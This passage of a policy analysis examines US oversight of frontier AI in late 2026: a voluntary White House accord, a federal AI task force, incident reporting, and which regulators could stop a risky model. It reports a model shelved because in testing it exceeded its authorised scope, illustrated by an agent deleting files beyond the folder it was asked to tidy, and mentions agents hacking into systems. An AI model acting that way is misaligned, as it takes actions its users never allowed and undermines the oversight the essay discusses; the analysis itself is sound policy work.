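In the meantime, American policy relies on promises. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to start calling AI "super intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) mentions a poll in which 9% preferred the new name and 53% preferred "artificial intelligence".

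Each company made four commitments, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

1. It will have internal controls to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, during training as well as in use. These cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
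2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from both the internal team and the outsiders, and make sure the company deals with what they find.

The first commitment goes further than most proposals for approval before release, because it also covers training and testing. A company that kept it properly would have been watching its agents when they reached Hugging Face. But each company decides its own controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord provides for no common auditor or single method of testing, although the companies are to meet regularly to set standards. Those meetings carry some legal risk, as plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing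 developers of coordinating to slow AI down, according to Crowell & Moring.

Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that some of the companies were already doing part of this or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Even Amodei, who signed the accord, said the way to address the risks was still under discussion.

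The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. The signatories conceded only that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time".

Other laws might still apply to a broken promise. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often treated a broken privacy promise as deception. It could try the same argument against a company that advertised independent audits that never took place, but it would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the president's AI task force, and since *Slaughter* the president can dismiss him for any reason.

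At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the controls by 31 December 2026, according to CNA (2026). They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that date to review compliance. This is only a target, so a company whose committee first meets in March would not break its voluntary commitment.

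### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. Its head, Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

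The group's charter favours industry. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the group would rely mainly on companies to manage risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. It is to review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents, and recommend better ways to respond under existing laws. The president can extend the group's work or move its functions to a government agency, so it could lead to a permanent overseer without a vote in Congress, though that agency would have no new legal powers.

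The group adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological threats, and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). David Sacks, who co-chairs the council, persuaded Trump to drop a stricter version of the June order.

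The group has 120 days to write its own report. That period ends on 1 February 2027 if it is counted from Trump's announcement, or on 12 February if it is counted from the adoption of the charter. The companies' auditors may start as late as 31 December. If they do, the group will have at most six weeks of their work to draw on.

Clayton rejects a pause in AI development and thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with the harm, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He compares his approach to early aviation, when the government "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". Aviation's later history weakens his argument. In 1996, after a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing 110 people, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's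 duties because critics thought it conflicted with safety.

He has been firmer on reporting incidents. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the group said that telling the victims and repairing the damage was a national-security duty and not optional. It warned that it would not tolerate late reports and said it expected companies to cooperate with police. But it did not say how it would check compliance or what the penalty would be, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. On 17 October Clayton was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory, which suggests that the duty he had described was not yet law.

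A company might comply anyway, since the Commerce Department has already shown that it can take a developer's models off the market overnight. That gives the administration a good deal of informal power. It also means that a company can't predict what will happen if it reports late, and that the administration might treat a friend of the president more gently than a critic.

### A model that exceeds its instructions

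On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, which is what its users had allowed it to do. For example, an agent asked to tidy one folder on a company's server exceeds its scope if it deletes files in another folder, even if the deletions were meant to help.

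OpenAI deserves credit for shelving the model, which cost it sales. But the decision was its own, and another developer might have decided differently. Suppose a developer gets the same test results on 1 September and plans to give the model to outside partners and put it on sale everywhere on 15 October. The table shows each candidate's position under the arrangements of December 2026. For the new regulator, it assumes that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act.

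| Candidate | When it would learn of the results | Could it forbid release? | Could it forbid internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 1 September | Yes | Yes |
| CAISI and the NSA | From 15 September, if the developer takes part | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | When the developer chooses | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Around 15 October | Only in the EU | Probably not |
| New US regulator, under the FRONTIER Act | Within six months, or days in an emergency | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent | Yes, on the same condition |
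| UN panel, Shanghai organisation, US-China dialogue | From the news | No | No |

The two American agencies might not get the model even on 15 September. The NSA selects models by their ability to hack, and a model can be prone to overstepping its limits without being better at hacking than the last one. If the model did qualify, officials could find the problem and ask the developer to wait. The Commerce Department could go further and send another export-control letter. June's letter covered foreign employees, so a similar one would stop the developer's Canadian engineers from using the model, while their American colleagues could keep using it.

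European law requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model for the European market will cross a computing threshold. From this notice, the AI Office learns that the model exists but not how it behaved in tests. Developers who have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send a detailed safety report, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The Office could then act quickly, but the law largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

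Under the FRONTIER Act, deleting the wrong files probably wouldn't count as an imminent risk of catastrophe, so the government might not hear of the results until the licensed verifier's next six-monthly report.

The accord would do less than it appears to. By January the developer should have an auditor, who would check whether its controls were working as intended. In this case they were, because the tests caught the problem. The auditor could honestly approve the controls while the model went on exceeding its instructions, and would have no duty to tell the government. The board's committee would be more useful, since it is supposed to make sure the company fixes problems. It could insist on keeping the model off the internet until the problem was fixed.

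Suppose the developer cancels the release on 10 September, much as OpenAI did. Nearly every date in the table would no longer apply, because the government's 30 days count back from a release to partners and the European report is due when a model goes on sale. But the developer's own staff may still be using the model, perhaps to write code for the next one. Cancelling the release out of caution for the public would therefore leave outsiders knowing less about the risk inside the company.

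California is a partial exception. Its 2025 law requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state might hear about the model by December, but state officials couldn't order the company to stop using it. A judge could if California won its lawsuit against OpenAI or a similar lawsuit, but winning would probably take years.

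The simplest fix would be to tie the report to the test result instead of the release. A developer whose model exceeded its limits in a serious test could have three days to tell CAISI, even if it no longer planned to sell the model. CAISI could receive such reports without an agreed definition of a safe model, but it would need to pass them to someone with the legal power to act on them.
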